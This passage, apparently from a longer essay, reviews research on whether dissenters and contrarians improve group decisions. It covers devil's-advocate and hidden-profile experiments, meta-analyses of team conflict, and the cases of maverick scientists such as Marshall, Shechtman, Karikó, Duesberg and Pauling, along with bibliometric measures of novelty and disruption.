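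However, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. This is compatible with Nemeth's results if a devil's advocate is better than no dissent on some tasks but worse than a real dissenter.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members initially favoured the same option, and in others they were split two to one. Some groups of both kinds also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and a real split did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Members' confidence helped to explain the difference, which suggests that real disagreement made people less sure of themselves. That effect would itself benefit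 a group of overconfident experts.

Genuine and assigned dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. People in this position often keep putting money into a losing choice. This tendency was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. A team that already has a silent dissenter like the geologist might therefore try officially assigning him to object before recruiting another contrarian.

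Nemeth describes a substitute that she thinks comes close to genuine dissent. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing the case against the purchase and then answer questions about it. Spending days on the case may produce some of the conviction that a ten-minute turn as devil's advocate lacks, but Nemeth offers the practice as an example, not a tested result.

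### Can a mistaken dissenter improve a decision?

Nemeth claims that dissent improves people's thinking whether or not the dissenter is right. In *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) say that dissent also improves decisions on balance, even when the dissenter is wrong and not valued by colleagues. If so, a group could worry much less about whether the contrarians it hires have good judgement.

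Nemeth's two experiments can't show that dissent helps a group choose correctly. There is no correct amount to award for pain and suffering, so a more balanced list of thoughts about the case isn't a more accurate one. In the management experiment, researchers graded participants' solutions, but participants only had to propose solutions, not choose one to rely on. Both experiments measured variety of thought. That is valuable to a group that needs more ideas about how a dam might fail, but it leaves open whether the group would then pick the right ones.

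To test whether groups decide correctly, researchers need a problem that has a right answer and that groups often get wrong. Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, in which each member has part of the information and the best option looks poor to everyone until they combine what they know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten characteristics, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but no member had enough information to see this alone.

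| | What each member had read | What the three had read between them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Each of the other candidates | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose the best candidate for a pilot's job. All three members had read the same good points about the weaker candidates, but each had read different bad points, so a group that discussed only what its members had in common would choose the wrong pilot. The researchers asked each student for a private first choice and used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew things the others didn't.

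| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had read everything | 19 | 100% |

Nemeth's claim has some support even when the measure is correctness. Groups did better when their members disagreed, even though nobody had started with the right answer. The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in the groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members found that they all had the same favourite and stopped without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

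But whether the dissenter was right mattered even more. Disagreement among people who were all wrong raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, though about three quarters of these groups still chose the wrong pilot. Having someone who was right raised the rate by another 36 points. Some of that increase may reflect ability, since the students who picked C from such misleading information may have been better judges to begin with.

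The evidence for the 19-point difference is also thin. Only two of the 28 groups that agreed found the right answer. If one more had, the difference between them and the groups with mistaken dissenters would no longer have been statistically significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 35 points, so the benefit of a mistaken dissenter could be large or very small.

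Other hidden-profile experiments don't settle the matter. When Stasser and Titus introduced the task in 1985, 12% of the groups they had set up to disagree chose correctly, compared with 24% of those set up to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this was a poor test, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the pattern of opinions the experimenters intended. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, no group that agreed found the answer, and only 5% of those with a lone dissenter did. Half the groups succeeded when all three members disagreed with one another, but there were only three options, so one member was bound to be right.

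Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, ran a similar experiment with 30 groups, some of which first had training in how group discussions go wrong. Overall, dissent made no significant difference to the quality of their decisions. Among the few groups without training, those that disagreed did somewhat better, but the result was too weak to support a firm conclusion. Members who disagreed spent more of the discussion on information that favoured their own first choice, but dissent also made them less biased in how they weighed the information they heard.

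### When the majority is right

In every hidden-profile group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied, most or all members started with the wrong answer, so a dissenter had no correct majority to mislead and could hardly do any harm. The only groups that started out mostly right were those whose members had read all the information, and they had little to argue about.

A real team is often right before anyone objects. Suppose the dam team's majority is wrong about ten decisions in a hundred. If a mistaken dissenter leads the team to correct 19% of these, as in the pilot experiment, it gains about two correct decisions. If he also talks the team out of more than about two of the 90 decisions it had right, he does more harm than good. For a team that is wrong 30 times in a hundred, the same dissenter adds nearly six correct decisions, and he does net harm only if he talks it out of more than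 about 8% of the 70 it had right. A mistaken dissenter's value therefore depends on how often his colleagues are wrong and how easily he can mislead them, and the hidden-profile experiments measured neither.

They also gave the group the information it needed. The students could find the best pilot by telling one another what they had read, and disagreement made them share more. If nobody on the dam team knows that the rock under the dam is dissolving, the team can't discover it through discussion alone. It would need someone who knows about rock, or at least someone who insists on drilling to check it.

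The students who disagreed weren't contrarians either. They agreed on what makes a good pilot, but had read slightly different lists and drawn different conclusions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend that organisations set up committees whose members start with different opinions, and a group can often do this with its existing members. The dam team could give its members different parts of the evidence, have each write down a conclusion before the meeting, and start by discussing the conclusions that differ. This wouldn't help the team question a premise that every member shares. Questioning such premises is the main reason to hire someone like the geologist, but no one in these experiments rejected a premise that the rest of the group shared.

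Minorities also win more easily in experiments like these than they usually do. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. A contrarian who makes colleagues think harder may still lose nearly every vote, and must be willing to keep working with them afterwards.

### Dissent and innovation at work

Surveys of working teams suggest that dissent is useful only when colleagues are prepared to use it. De Dreu and West (2001) found that teams with more minority dissent, meaning disagreement by one or a few members, were more innovative, but only if members took a large part in decisions. De Dreu (2002) found a similar pattern for reflexivity, a team's habit of discussing its aims and methods. If a manager makes all the decisions alone, or the team never reconsiders its methods, an objection is unlikely to change the team's work.

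How members feel about the team also matters. *Social Identification, Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2019) surveyed 355 members of 76 American healthcare teams, which had worked together for just over three years on average. Members answered questions adapted from De Dreu and West about how often one or two people disagree with the rest. Team leaders rated innovation, such as new guidelines and new ways of running a clinic. Dissent was associated with more innovation in teams whose members identified strongly with the team, and with less innovation where they didn't. The paper's explanation is that members who feel attached to a team see an objection as a contribution to its work, while others take it as a slight on their competence or suspect the dissenter of acting out of self-interest.

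A contrarian who rejects a group's premises may do the most good in a close-knit group, but such a group may also be the least likely to hire them. The survey also doesn't show that the group would welcome a contrarian it hired, because the dissenters in these healthcare teams were mostly nurses, doctors and other professionals whose right to an opinion nobody disputed.

Innovation is also a doubtful measure of success for a safety-critical group. A clinic that adopts five new procedures counts as more innovative than one that adopts none, even if two of the five harm patients. The surveys, like Nemeth's experiments, are better evidence of whether dissent helps a group develop and adopt new ideas than of whether the group adopts the right ones.

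The evidence on dissent among senior managers looks worse. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) combined data from 78 articles about disagreement over a company's strategy. According to InnovationMap, all but a few of these articles predicted that companies would benefit from such disagreement, and the rest made no prediction. Van Knippenberg, who worked on the analysis, told InnovationMap that the evidence "really points the other way." Unlike people in laboratory experiments, managers who disagree about strategy have to carry out the decision together afterwards.

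### What conflict goes with

A much larger body of research asks team members how much conflict they experience and relates the answers to performance. Researchers hoped that task conflict, which is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, would turn out to be the useful kind, unlike relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Their estimates for task conflict have moved around as studies accumulated:

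- De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined 25 samples and found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and team performance.
- De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) combined 95 samples and found a correlation of −0.01, which is practically nothing.
- Yuan, Yin and Sun (2026), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, combined 211 samples and found a correlation of −0.09.

A correlation of −0.09 is small. If conflict and performance are both normally distributed, about 47% of teams with above-average task conflict perform above average, compared with 53% of teams with below-average task conflict. For relationship conflict, where the 2026 analysis found a correlation of −0.28, the figures are 41% and 59%.

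Yuan and colleagues also looked at process conflict (disagreement about how to do the work) and status conflict (struggles over members' standing in the team). They estimated how much each correlation varies across settings. The last column of the table follows from their averages and this variation, assuming the true correlations are normally distributed.

| Type of conflict | Samples | Average correlation with performance | Settings in which the correlation is positive |
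|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 211 | −0.09 | 38% |
| Relationship | 204 | −0.28 | 14% |
| Process | 40 | −0.33 | 7% |
| Status | 15 | −0.38 | 1% |

Task conflict is associated with better performance in many settings, while struggles over status almost never are, although 15 samples are too few to be sure about status. It is harder to tell in which settings task conflict helps. Yuan and colleagues found no significant positive relationship between task conflict and any measure of performance they examined, including innovation and decision quality. The relationship was more negative in larger teams and in teams doing routine production or service work, and less negative in individualistic countries.

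These correlations don't show that conflict makes teams perform badly. A failing team has more to argue about, and its members may remember their arguments differently once they know how the project turned out. Some of the apparent harm also seems to come from how researchers collected the data. The correlation for task conflict was 0.18 lower when teams rated their own performance, and 0.14 lower when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time.

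The wording of the questions made an even bigger difference. Most studies of task conflict use an older questionnaire about "conflicts" and disagreements in general, but some use a newer one about debates and discussions. Correlations were 0.29 higher with the newer questionnaire, enough to turn a slightly negative average into a positive one. It also separated task conflict from personal friction much better, so many people who report task conflict on the older questionnaire may be remembering a quarrel.

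This partly explains why surveys and experiments disagree. Nemeth's experiments isolate one person's objection to one decision, and the objector leaves when the session ends. The surveys record months of friction among people who may disagree about several things at once and have to keep working together. Yuan and colleagues counted only conflict that team members said they had experienced, so an objection that changed everyone's mind without causing friction might not have been counted. But a hiring manager has to deal with the whole person for years, and in that respect the surveys are closer to her situation.

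### Careful dissenters and abrasive ones

Lindred Greer, who studies organisational behaviour at Stanford, thinks researchers have paid too much attention to how much conflict a team has and too little to who is involved in it. MacBride (2015) describes two studies by Greer and her colleagues. In one, 571 postgraduate business students in India formed 120 teams, played a decision-making game and then rated the conflict in their teams. In the other, the researchers surveyed 41 existing teams at a large Dutch financial company. Teams with a lone dissenter or a small dissenting minority did better than both teams in which everyone agreed and teams in which everyone disagreed.

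The dissenters who helped were so tactful that their colleagues, when asked afterwards, didn't realise there had been a conflict. MacBride calls such a person a devil's advocate, but Greer's example is a member of a start-up who knows that a way of coding a website caused trouble at a previous company. This person believes the objection, so the dissent is authentic. The person also knows something relevant that the rest of the team doesn't, and explains it well. Greer and her colleagues didn't decide who would dissent, so the teams may have done better simply because they had someone that perceptive. The person they describe is more like the dam team's courteous senior engineer than its geologist.

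Liane Davey's *New Research on Healthy Conflict* describes three further studies, in universities and workplaces, that separate "principled dissenters", who push a team to consider alternatives, from "bad apples", whose behaviour persistently damages the group. In her summary, conflict can improve performance if it concerns the task, involves only a few people and comes from a principled dissenter. The distinction is of limited help to a hiring panel because bad apples are defined by the harm they do, and the panel can't tell whether a candidate is one until he has done it.

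The correlations for relationship and status conflict are a better guide to the harm abrasive colleagues may do. The dam team's statistician, who interrupts people and fights over credit, would create both kinds of conflict. In studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that the correlation between relationship conflict and performance became more negative over time. A group that judges an abrasive recruit by his first few months may therefore underestimate the harm, although the correlations don't measure how much harm any one person did.

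Personal friction can also spoil otherwise useful disagreements. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict was more harmful in samples where it tended to occur together with relationship conflict. They estimate that if the correlation between the two kinds of conflict rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the correlation between task conflict and performance falls by about 0.24. Once colleagues dislike a person, they may hear a correction to their figures as another insult, so that person's good objections do less good.

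The experiments on disagreeableness and originality gave little sign that abrasive people have the better ideas that might justify these costs. If two candidates reject the same premise, a group should therefore prefer the one who can say so without antagonizing colleagues.

### Dissenters who join and stay

None of these studies compares a group that hired a contrarian with a similar group that hired the next-best candidate. The experimenters assigned opinions and roles, or grouped people by opinions they had formed half an hour earlier. Even in studies of working professionals, such as a quasi-experiment with 199 of them in 57 groups, the researchers varied whether a group had a devil's advocate and how open to change its organisation was, but not who joined the group.

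The experiments are also too short to show what happens to dissenters over time. The pilot experiment took about 100 minutes, so nobody could resign, lose a promotion or be left out of later meetings. Surveys of existing teams miss the dissenters who have already left. If dissenters who get on badly with their colleagues soon leave, surveys will make dissent look more comfortable than it is. They could also make it look less useful than it is, if the people who left had the most to contribute.

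The participants were mainly students, managers, office workers and healthcare staff. Some healthcare teams make decisions that can kill people, but the survey of those teams measured innovation rather than harm to patients. An experimenter can tell a group the same day whether it chose the right fictional pilot, whereas the dam team may wait decades to learn whether it was right. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' most successful groups had a member who was right from the start, and they could recognise this by pooling facts they already had.

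To test fairly whether a contrarian recruit helps a group find errors, researchers could take groups with two equally good finalists, one who shares the group's premises and one who rejects them, and draw lots to decide which to hire. They could then plant an error in each group's work and see whether the group finds it. If groups with a conventional recruit found the error half the time and groups with a contrarian found it 60% of the time, the researchers would need about 390 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few safety-critical fields have that many research groups, and fewer still have that many willing to choose their staff by lot.

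## Maverick scientists and publication records

Historians can follow a maverick for decades, far longer than the experiments on dissent lasted. People who favour hiring contrarians often point to scientists who turned out to be right after colleagues dismissed them, but critics can point to others who were wrong and did great harm. A group has to judge a contrarian before it knows whether they are right. The useful details are therefore what test could settle the dispute, how soon anyone ran it, who could check the result, and what consequences the mistake had.

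### The bacterium that causes ulcers

Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, describes a medical elite that didn't want to hear it was wrong about ulcers, while the Australian physician Barry Marshall watched patients suffer from a disease he knew how to cure. Kao (2000) writes that doctors widely ridiculed the discovery, and that Marshall swallowed the bacteria and documented his own ulcers. Marshall never develops an ulcer in the detailed histories, which are less dramatic.

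The discovery began by accident in 1979, when Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from the stomach, which most doctors considered too acidic for bacteria to live in. Marshall, a trainee, joined the hospital's gastroenterology department for six months in 1981. According to the philosopher Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), the head of the department suggested that he help Warren. In 1982 they examined samples from 100 patients. Separate departments recorded the symptoms, the examinations and the bacteria, and nobody saw a patient's full results until the statistician had all the data. The bacteria were present in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach, and in 80% of those with stomach ulcers.

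Finding the bacteria in ulcer patients didn't prove that they caused ulcers, because they might settle where the stomach is already damaged. Marshall and Warren acknowledged this gap in their 1984 paper. That year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and within ten days had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but recovered before an ulcer could form. The better test was to kill the bacteria and see whether patients' ulcers came back. Marshall and his colleagues ran this test on 100 patients between 1985 and 1987, assigning treatments at random. Within a year ulcers had returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who didn't. Critics replied that bismuth, one of the drugs in the trial, might protect the stomach in some other way. An Austrian team then ran a trial without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 2% of patients who took antibiotics with an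 acid-reducing drug and 85% of those who took the acid-reducing drug alone.

Marshall did face opposition. In 1983 an Australian gastroenterology society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its meeting but rejected his. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that the editor of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the 1984 paper but had trouble finding reviewers who agreed it was important. He published it anyway. Microbiologists, who had no theory of ulcers to defend, took an interest as soon as Marshall spoke at their 1983 meeting in Brussels, and several began finding the bacteria in patients. *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018) found that about 10% of research articles on peptic ulcers published in 1986 cited the 1984 paper.

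Warren and Marshall published their first letters in *The Lancet* in June 1983. Less than eleven years later, in February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Researchers spent much of that time gathering evidence that sceptics were entitled to ask for. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, calls the evidence of the mid-1980s meagre, and says that even gastroenterologists who liked the idea resented conference speakers who pushed it without careful experiments. The sceptics also had evidence of their own: as Science-Based Medicine points out, reducing stomach acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, although the ulcers usually came back. The delay after Marshall's trial appeared in 1988 is harder to excuse, and many doctors were still prescribing only antacids in 1996.

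In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he used a stain that doesn't show spiral bacteria well. Many writers blame his study for ending research on a bacterial cause of ulcers, and Zollman used the episode to illustrate how a community can drop a good idea too early. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked the claim about Palmer's influence by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them in passing, whereas 145 contained the word "acid" or a variant. Researchers had therefore largely abandoned the bacterial idea before Palmer published, at least in English-language journals.

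Singer and Garzino Demo follow the older account in crediting dissenters with saving the bacterial theory. A few researchers kept reporting bacteria in stomachs, but hardly any of them thought the bacteria caused ulcers, and Warren wasn't following up their work when he noticed bacteria himself. The case is better evidence for letting a curious trainee pursue an odd observation than for employing someone to defend an unpopular theory for thirty years.

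### Quasicrystals and messenger RNA

In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman, on leave at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, and the electrons formed a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers thought this was impossible. They defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, and no such arrangement can have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor. The most likely explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and appear to have a forbidden symmetry, but Shechtman looked for twins and found none.

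The head of Shechtman's research group told him to reread a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. One journal rejected his work, but *Physical Review Letters* published a paper by Shechtman and three colleagues in November 1984, and other laboratories soon made similar alloys and saw the same kind of diffraction pattern. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, insisted until his death in 1994 that the alloys were twinned crystals. Many crystallographers had a narrower objection. They trusted X-rays more than electrons, and the first samples were too small for good X-ray measurements. When French and Japanese teams grew larger samples in 1987, X-ray measurements confirmed the symmetry and most of the doubters accepted the finding. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

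Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, spent the 1990s trying to make medicines from messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for building proteins. Synthetic mRNA broke down quickly and provoked inflammation. Funders turned down her applications, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that replacing one of the molecule's building blocks with a slightly altered version largely prevented the inflammation. Any laboratory with the right immune cells could check this, but few people paid attention. The decisive test of the modified mRNA's practical value was the 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 43,000 volunteers. After the second dose, 8 people who received the vaccine developed Covid-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo.

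Karikó was a maverick but barely a contrarian. She and her critics agreed that the body's reaction to mRNA was a serious obstacle, but disagreed about whether anyone could overcome it. She spent years working on the problem they raised.

### HIV, vitamin C and cold fusion

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that AIDS came from recreational drugs and, later, from the anti-HIV drug AZT. People with haemophilia offered a good way to test this, because they needed clotting factor made from donated blood, and contaminated batches had infected some of them with HIV but not others. If HIV was harmless, the two groups should have died at similar rates. In 1995 Darby and colleagues reported that, among British patients with severe haemophilia,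 the yearly death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV but reached 81 per 1,000 in those with it. Duesberg blamed AZT for such deaths, but the death rate had begun to rise before doctors were prescribing the drug.

By then almost all specialists had rejected Duesberg's theory. Five years later Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, appointed him and several others who doubted that HIV causes AIDS to an advisory panel, alongside mainstream scientists. Mbeki's government delayed providing anti-HIV drugs. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) compared the number of people who got the drugs with the number the government could feasibly have treated, using neighbouring Botswana and Namibia as guides. It estimated that between 2000 and 2005 more than 330,000 people died and 35,000 babies were born with HIV because of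 the delay. The economist Nicoli Nattrass used South Africa's Western Cape province as the comparison and estimated 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Neither estimate measures Duesberg's share of the blame, since Mbeki and his ministers made the decisions and had other advisers.

Pauling, the opponent of quasicrystals, was himself a maverick in medicine. In 1970 he argued that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, and in 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took it had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from old hospital records. Doctors could have chosen healthier patients for the vitamin without meaning to, so the claim needed a randomised trial. The Mayo Clinic ran one and found no benefit in 1979. Pauling objected that most of its patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have weakened their immune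 systems. A second Mayo trial, in patients who had not had chemotherapy, also found no benefit. Pauling then objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon.

A 2013 review by Hemilä and Chalker, covering trials with more than 11,000 people, found that regular vitamin C didn't prevent colds in the general population but shortened adults' colds by about 8%. It also halved the number of colds among marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under extreme exertion. Researchers are still testing vitamin C against cancer, now by injection, which produces much higher levels in the blood than the Mayo Clinic's pills could. Some of Pauling's claims may yet prove right, but his evidence didn't justify his confidence in them.

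In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing an electric current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their evidence was heat that they couldn't otherwise explain. Within days, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, working partly from press reports because Fleischmann and Pons had released few details. Physicists pointed out that fusion on the claimed scale should have produced enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby. By May, several strong laboratories had reported failures, and in November a US government panel found no convincing evidence of fusion. Fleischmann and Pons continued their research for years. Google later funded a team of about 30 researchers to reinvestigate the claim, and in 2019 they also reported no evidence of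 fusion.

### How the six cases differ

| | Test that could settle the dispute | When others could see a result | What the mistake cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall and Warren | Kill the bacteria and see whether ulcers return | 1988, five years after their first letters | Years of relapses and operations while doctors doubted them |
| Shechtman | Make the alloy and look for twins | Soon after publication; X-rays by 1987 | Little outside his own career |
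| Karikó | Give altered mRNA to immune cells, then to people | 2005 for cells; 2020 for a large vaccine trial | An unknown delay to mRNA medicines |
| Duesberg | Compare similar patients with and without HIV | 1995, eight years after his first paper | Part of the responsibility for an estimated 330,000 deaths |
| Pauling | Randomised trials | 1979 and 1985 | Mostly wasted money, and false hope for patients |
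| Fleischmann and Pons | Measure heat and neutrons | Within weeks | Several million dollars and much laboratory time |

All six disputes had a test that outsiders could run, so having a testable idea does not distinguish the mavericks who were right. Duesberg and Pauling found a new objection each time a result went against them, but that does not establish that Marshall, Shechtman and Karikó had more respect for evidence. Marshall's main tests came out in his favour, so a hiring panel that admires his persistence can't tell from his story whether he would have abandoned his idea if they had failed.

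The vindicated mavericks seem to have done more to find their own mistakes. Marshall and Warren kept the people recording the results from influencing one another, and Shechtman looked for twinned crystals before he published. Fleischmann and Pons announced their result without publishing a comparison with ordinary water, an obvious check. It is reasonable to look for this habit of checking in a candidate, but six cases that historians chose because of how they ended are weak evidence that it distinguishes the mavericks who turn out to be right.

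Reputation was not a reliable guide to who was right. Duesberg and Pauling were among the most distinguished scientists in these disputes, while Marshall was a trainee. Pauling was wrong when he defended the orthodox view against Shechtman's quasicrystals, and at least badly overconfident when he challenged orthodoxy over vitamin C.

None of these people got a job because an orthodox group wanted a contrarian. Marshall was on a training placement, Shechtman was studying alloys, and Duesberg already had a post at Berkeley when he turned against the accepted view of AIDS. Karikó comes closest, since BioNTech hired her in 2013 for her work on mRNA, but the company already believed in mRNA, so she was no longer a dissenter there. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about how to treat people who develop unpopular views after they arrive. Royal Perth Hospital handled this well by giving Marshall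 samples, laboratory help and senior colleagues, one of whom told him to stop messing about and do a proper study.

Dams fail too rarely to give the dam team the kind of test that settled these disputes, so the geologist would need a quicker one, such as predicting what a drill will bring up from the rock. The South African deaths also show that settling a dispute among scientists may not be enough, since the government listened to Duesberg even though researchers had already refuted his theory.

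### The failures nobody remembers

A group considering a contrarian would like to know how often ideas that most experts reject turn out to be right. Famous cases can't show this. Suppose experts reject 1,000 ideas and 20 of them are right. If historians remember 15 of the 20 right ideas and only 10 of the 980 wrong ones, then 60% of the remembered ideas were right, although the true rate was 2%. If 200 of the 1,000 had been right and historians still remembered 15 right ideas and 10 wrong ones, the true rate would be 20%, but the remembered record would look the same. Even careful study of the 25 remembered ideas couldn't show whether the true rate was 2% or 20%.

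Historians also forget some of the people who were right. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis concluded in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers, and treated patients with a mixture of antibiotics. According to Science-Based Medicine, he claimed almost perfect results in 30,000 patients and, in 1967, asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would get his treatment and 50 the usual one. The government refused. The next year a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas for distributing an unapproved medicine. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall met Warren.

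Lykoudis was probably right, but he looked like a quack. He relied on patients' testimony, his notes didn't record how each patient fared, and he never identified the bacteria he was supposedly killing. The same article compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with a regimen that included pancreatic enzymes, and who also collected testimonials, fought regulators and asked for a proper trial. Gonzalez got his trial, and in results published in 2010, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his regimen lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. Most of the patients had picked their own treatment, so the comparison was imperfect, but it didn't support his regimen. Before their ideas were tested, an official would have had trouble telling the two men apart, and the best policy for both was a small, careful trial.

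Mavericks who are proved right also influence how their opponents are remembered. Radomski and colleagues trace the story about Palmer mainly to Warren and Marshall themselves. They also argue that whole fields rarely abandon or ignore a correct theory, and that more often the field splits and the argument continues in public. The usual examples of a field rejecting a correct theory are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. If Radomski and colleagues are right, a contrarian whose idea has no informed supporters is less promising than one on the losing side of a live dispute, though nobody can count the correct theories that disappeared without trace.

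### What databases of papers can measure

Databases of scientific papers avoid part of this problem because they include thousands of little-known researchers, but they omit projects that failed before publication. They also do not directly measure whether a paper was right, so researchers have devised scores based on citations and wording.

A disruption score measures whether later researchers use a paper in place of the work it built on. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references:

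disruption = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If the counts are 30, 10 and 60, the score is 0.2. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the maximum occurs when no one who cites the paper also cites its sources.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reported in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* that the average score of scientific papers had fallen by more than 90% since 1945. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that faulty records explain much of the fall. If a database has lost the reference list of the paper in the example, it cannot record later papers as citing those references. All 40 papers that cite the example paper then count towards *i*, and its score rises from 0.2 to 1. Older papers have more of these gaps. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) separately pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers scores. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline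 remains after such corrections. Either way, the score is a poor guide to an individual researcher, because missing data can raise it fivefold.

Novelty scores are based on what a paper combines. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined pairs of journals in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They compared how often papers cited two journals together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. A paper is conventional if its typical pair is common, and novel if its most unusual pairs are rare. About 9% of papers that were both highly conventional and highly novel became hits, meaning that they reached the top 5% for citations, compared with 5% to 6% of papers with only one of these qualities and about 2% of papers with neither.

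This result favours someone like the dam team's acoustician, who accepts most of what her colleagues believe and adds one unusual idea. Researchers whose work was unusual throughout did hardly better than average. But the journals a paper cites are a crude measure of its ideas. A biologist who cites a statistics journal may score as novel for using a standard method, and a geologist who rejects the central premise of dam safety could cite the same journals as everyone else.

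Neither novelty scores nor citation-based scores distinguish good work from bad. A paper that linked palladium electrodes to nuclear fusion would have looked highly novel in 1989, and the scientists who refuted cold fusion had to cite it. Talking colleagues out of publishing a false result may be the most valuable contribution someone can make to a safety-critical group, but it doesn't raise that person's scores because it leaves no paper to count.

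### Risk, newcomers and stars

Studies that use these measures suggest that unusual work is a gamble. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, mapped the connections between chemicals in millions of biomedical abstracts. Most papers stayed close to known connections. Papers that introduced new chemicals or new connections earned more citations on average, but the researchers estimated that the extra citations didn't make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. Winners of major prizes had taken more risks than other scientists, but this doesn't show that the risks were worth taking, because scientists who took the same risks and failed don't win prizes.

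Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found the same mix of higher risk and higher potential reward in papers that cited a pair of journals together for the first time. Citations to highly novel papers varied more widely, and these papers were more likely to end up among the most cited 1%, but recognition came slowly. Similarly, in the earlier calculation about the dam team's five projects, a contrarian raised the chances of both a breakthrough and a dangerous mistake. Citation studies can show the higher chance of a breakthrough but not of a dangerous mistake, since an uncited paper, unlike a wrong judgement about a dam, is usually harmless.

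Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work tended to have. A group that hires an outsider for a fresh view should expect much of the outsider's early work to be worse than a specialist's.

Established leaders may keep useful outsiders out of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field. Other scientists published about 8% more, and their additional papers drew on different sources and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The timing of the deaths had little to do with the state of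 the research, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most bibliometric studies provide. Few of the stars could have blocked rivals' grants or papers directly, so newcomers may have stayed away because the field looked closed to them.

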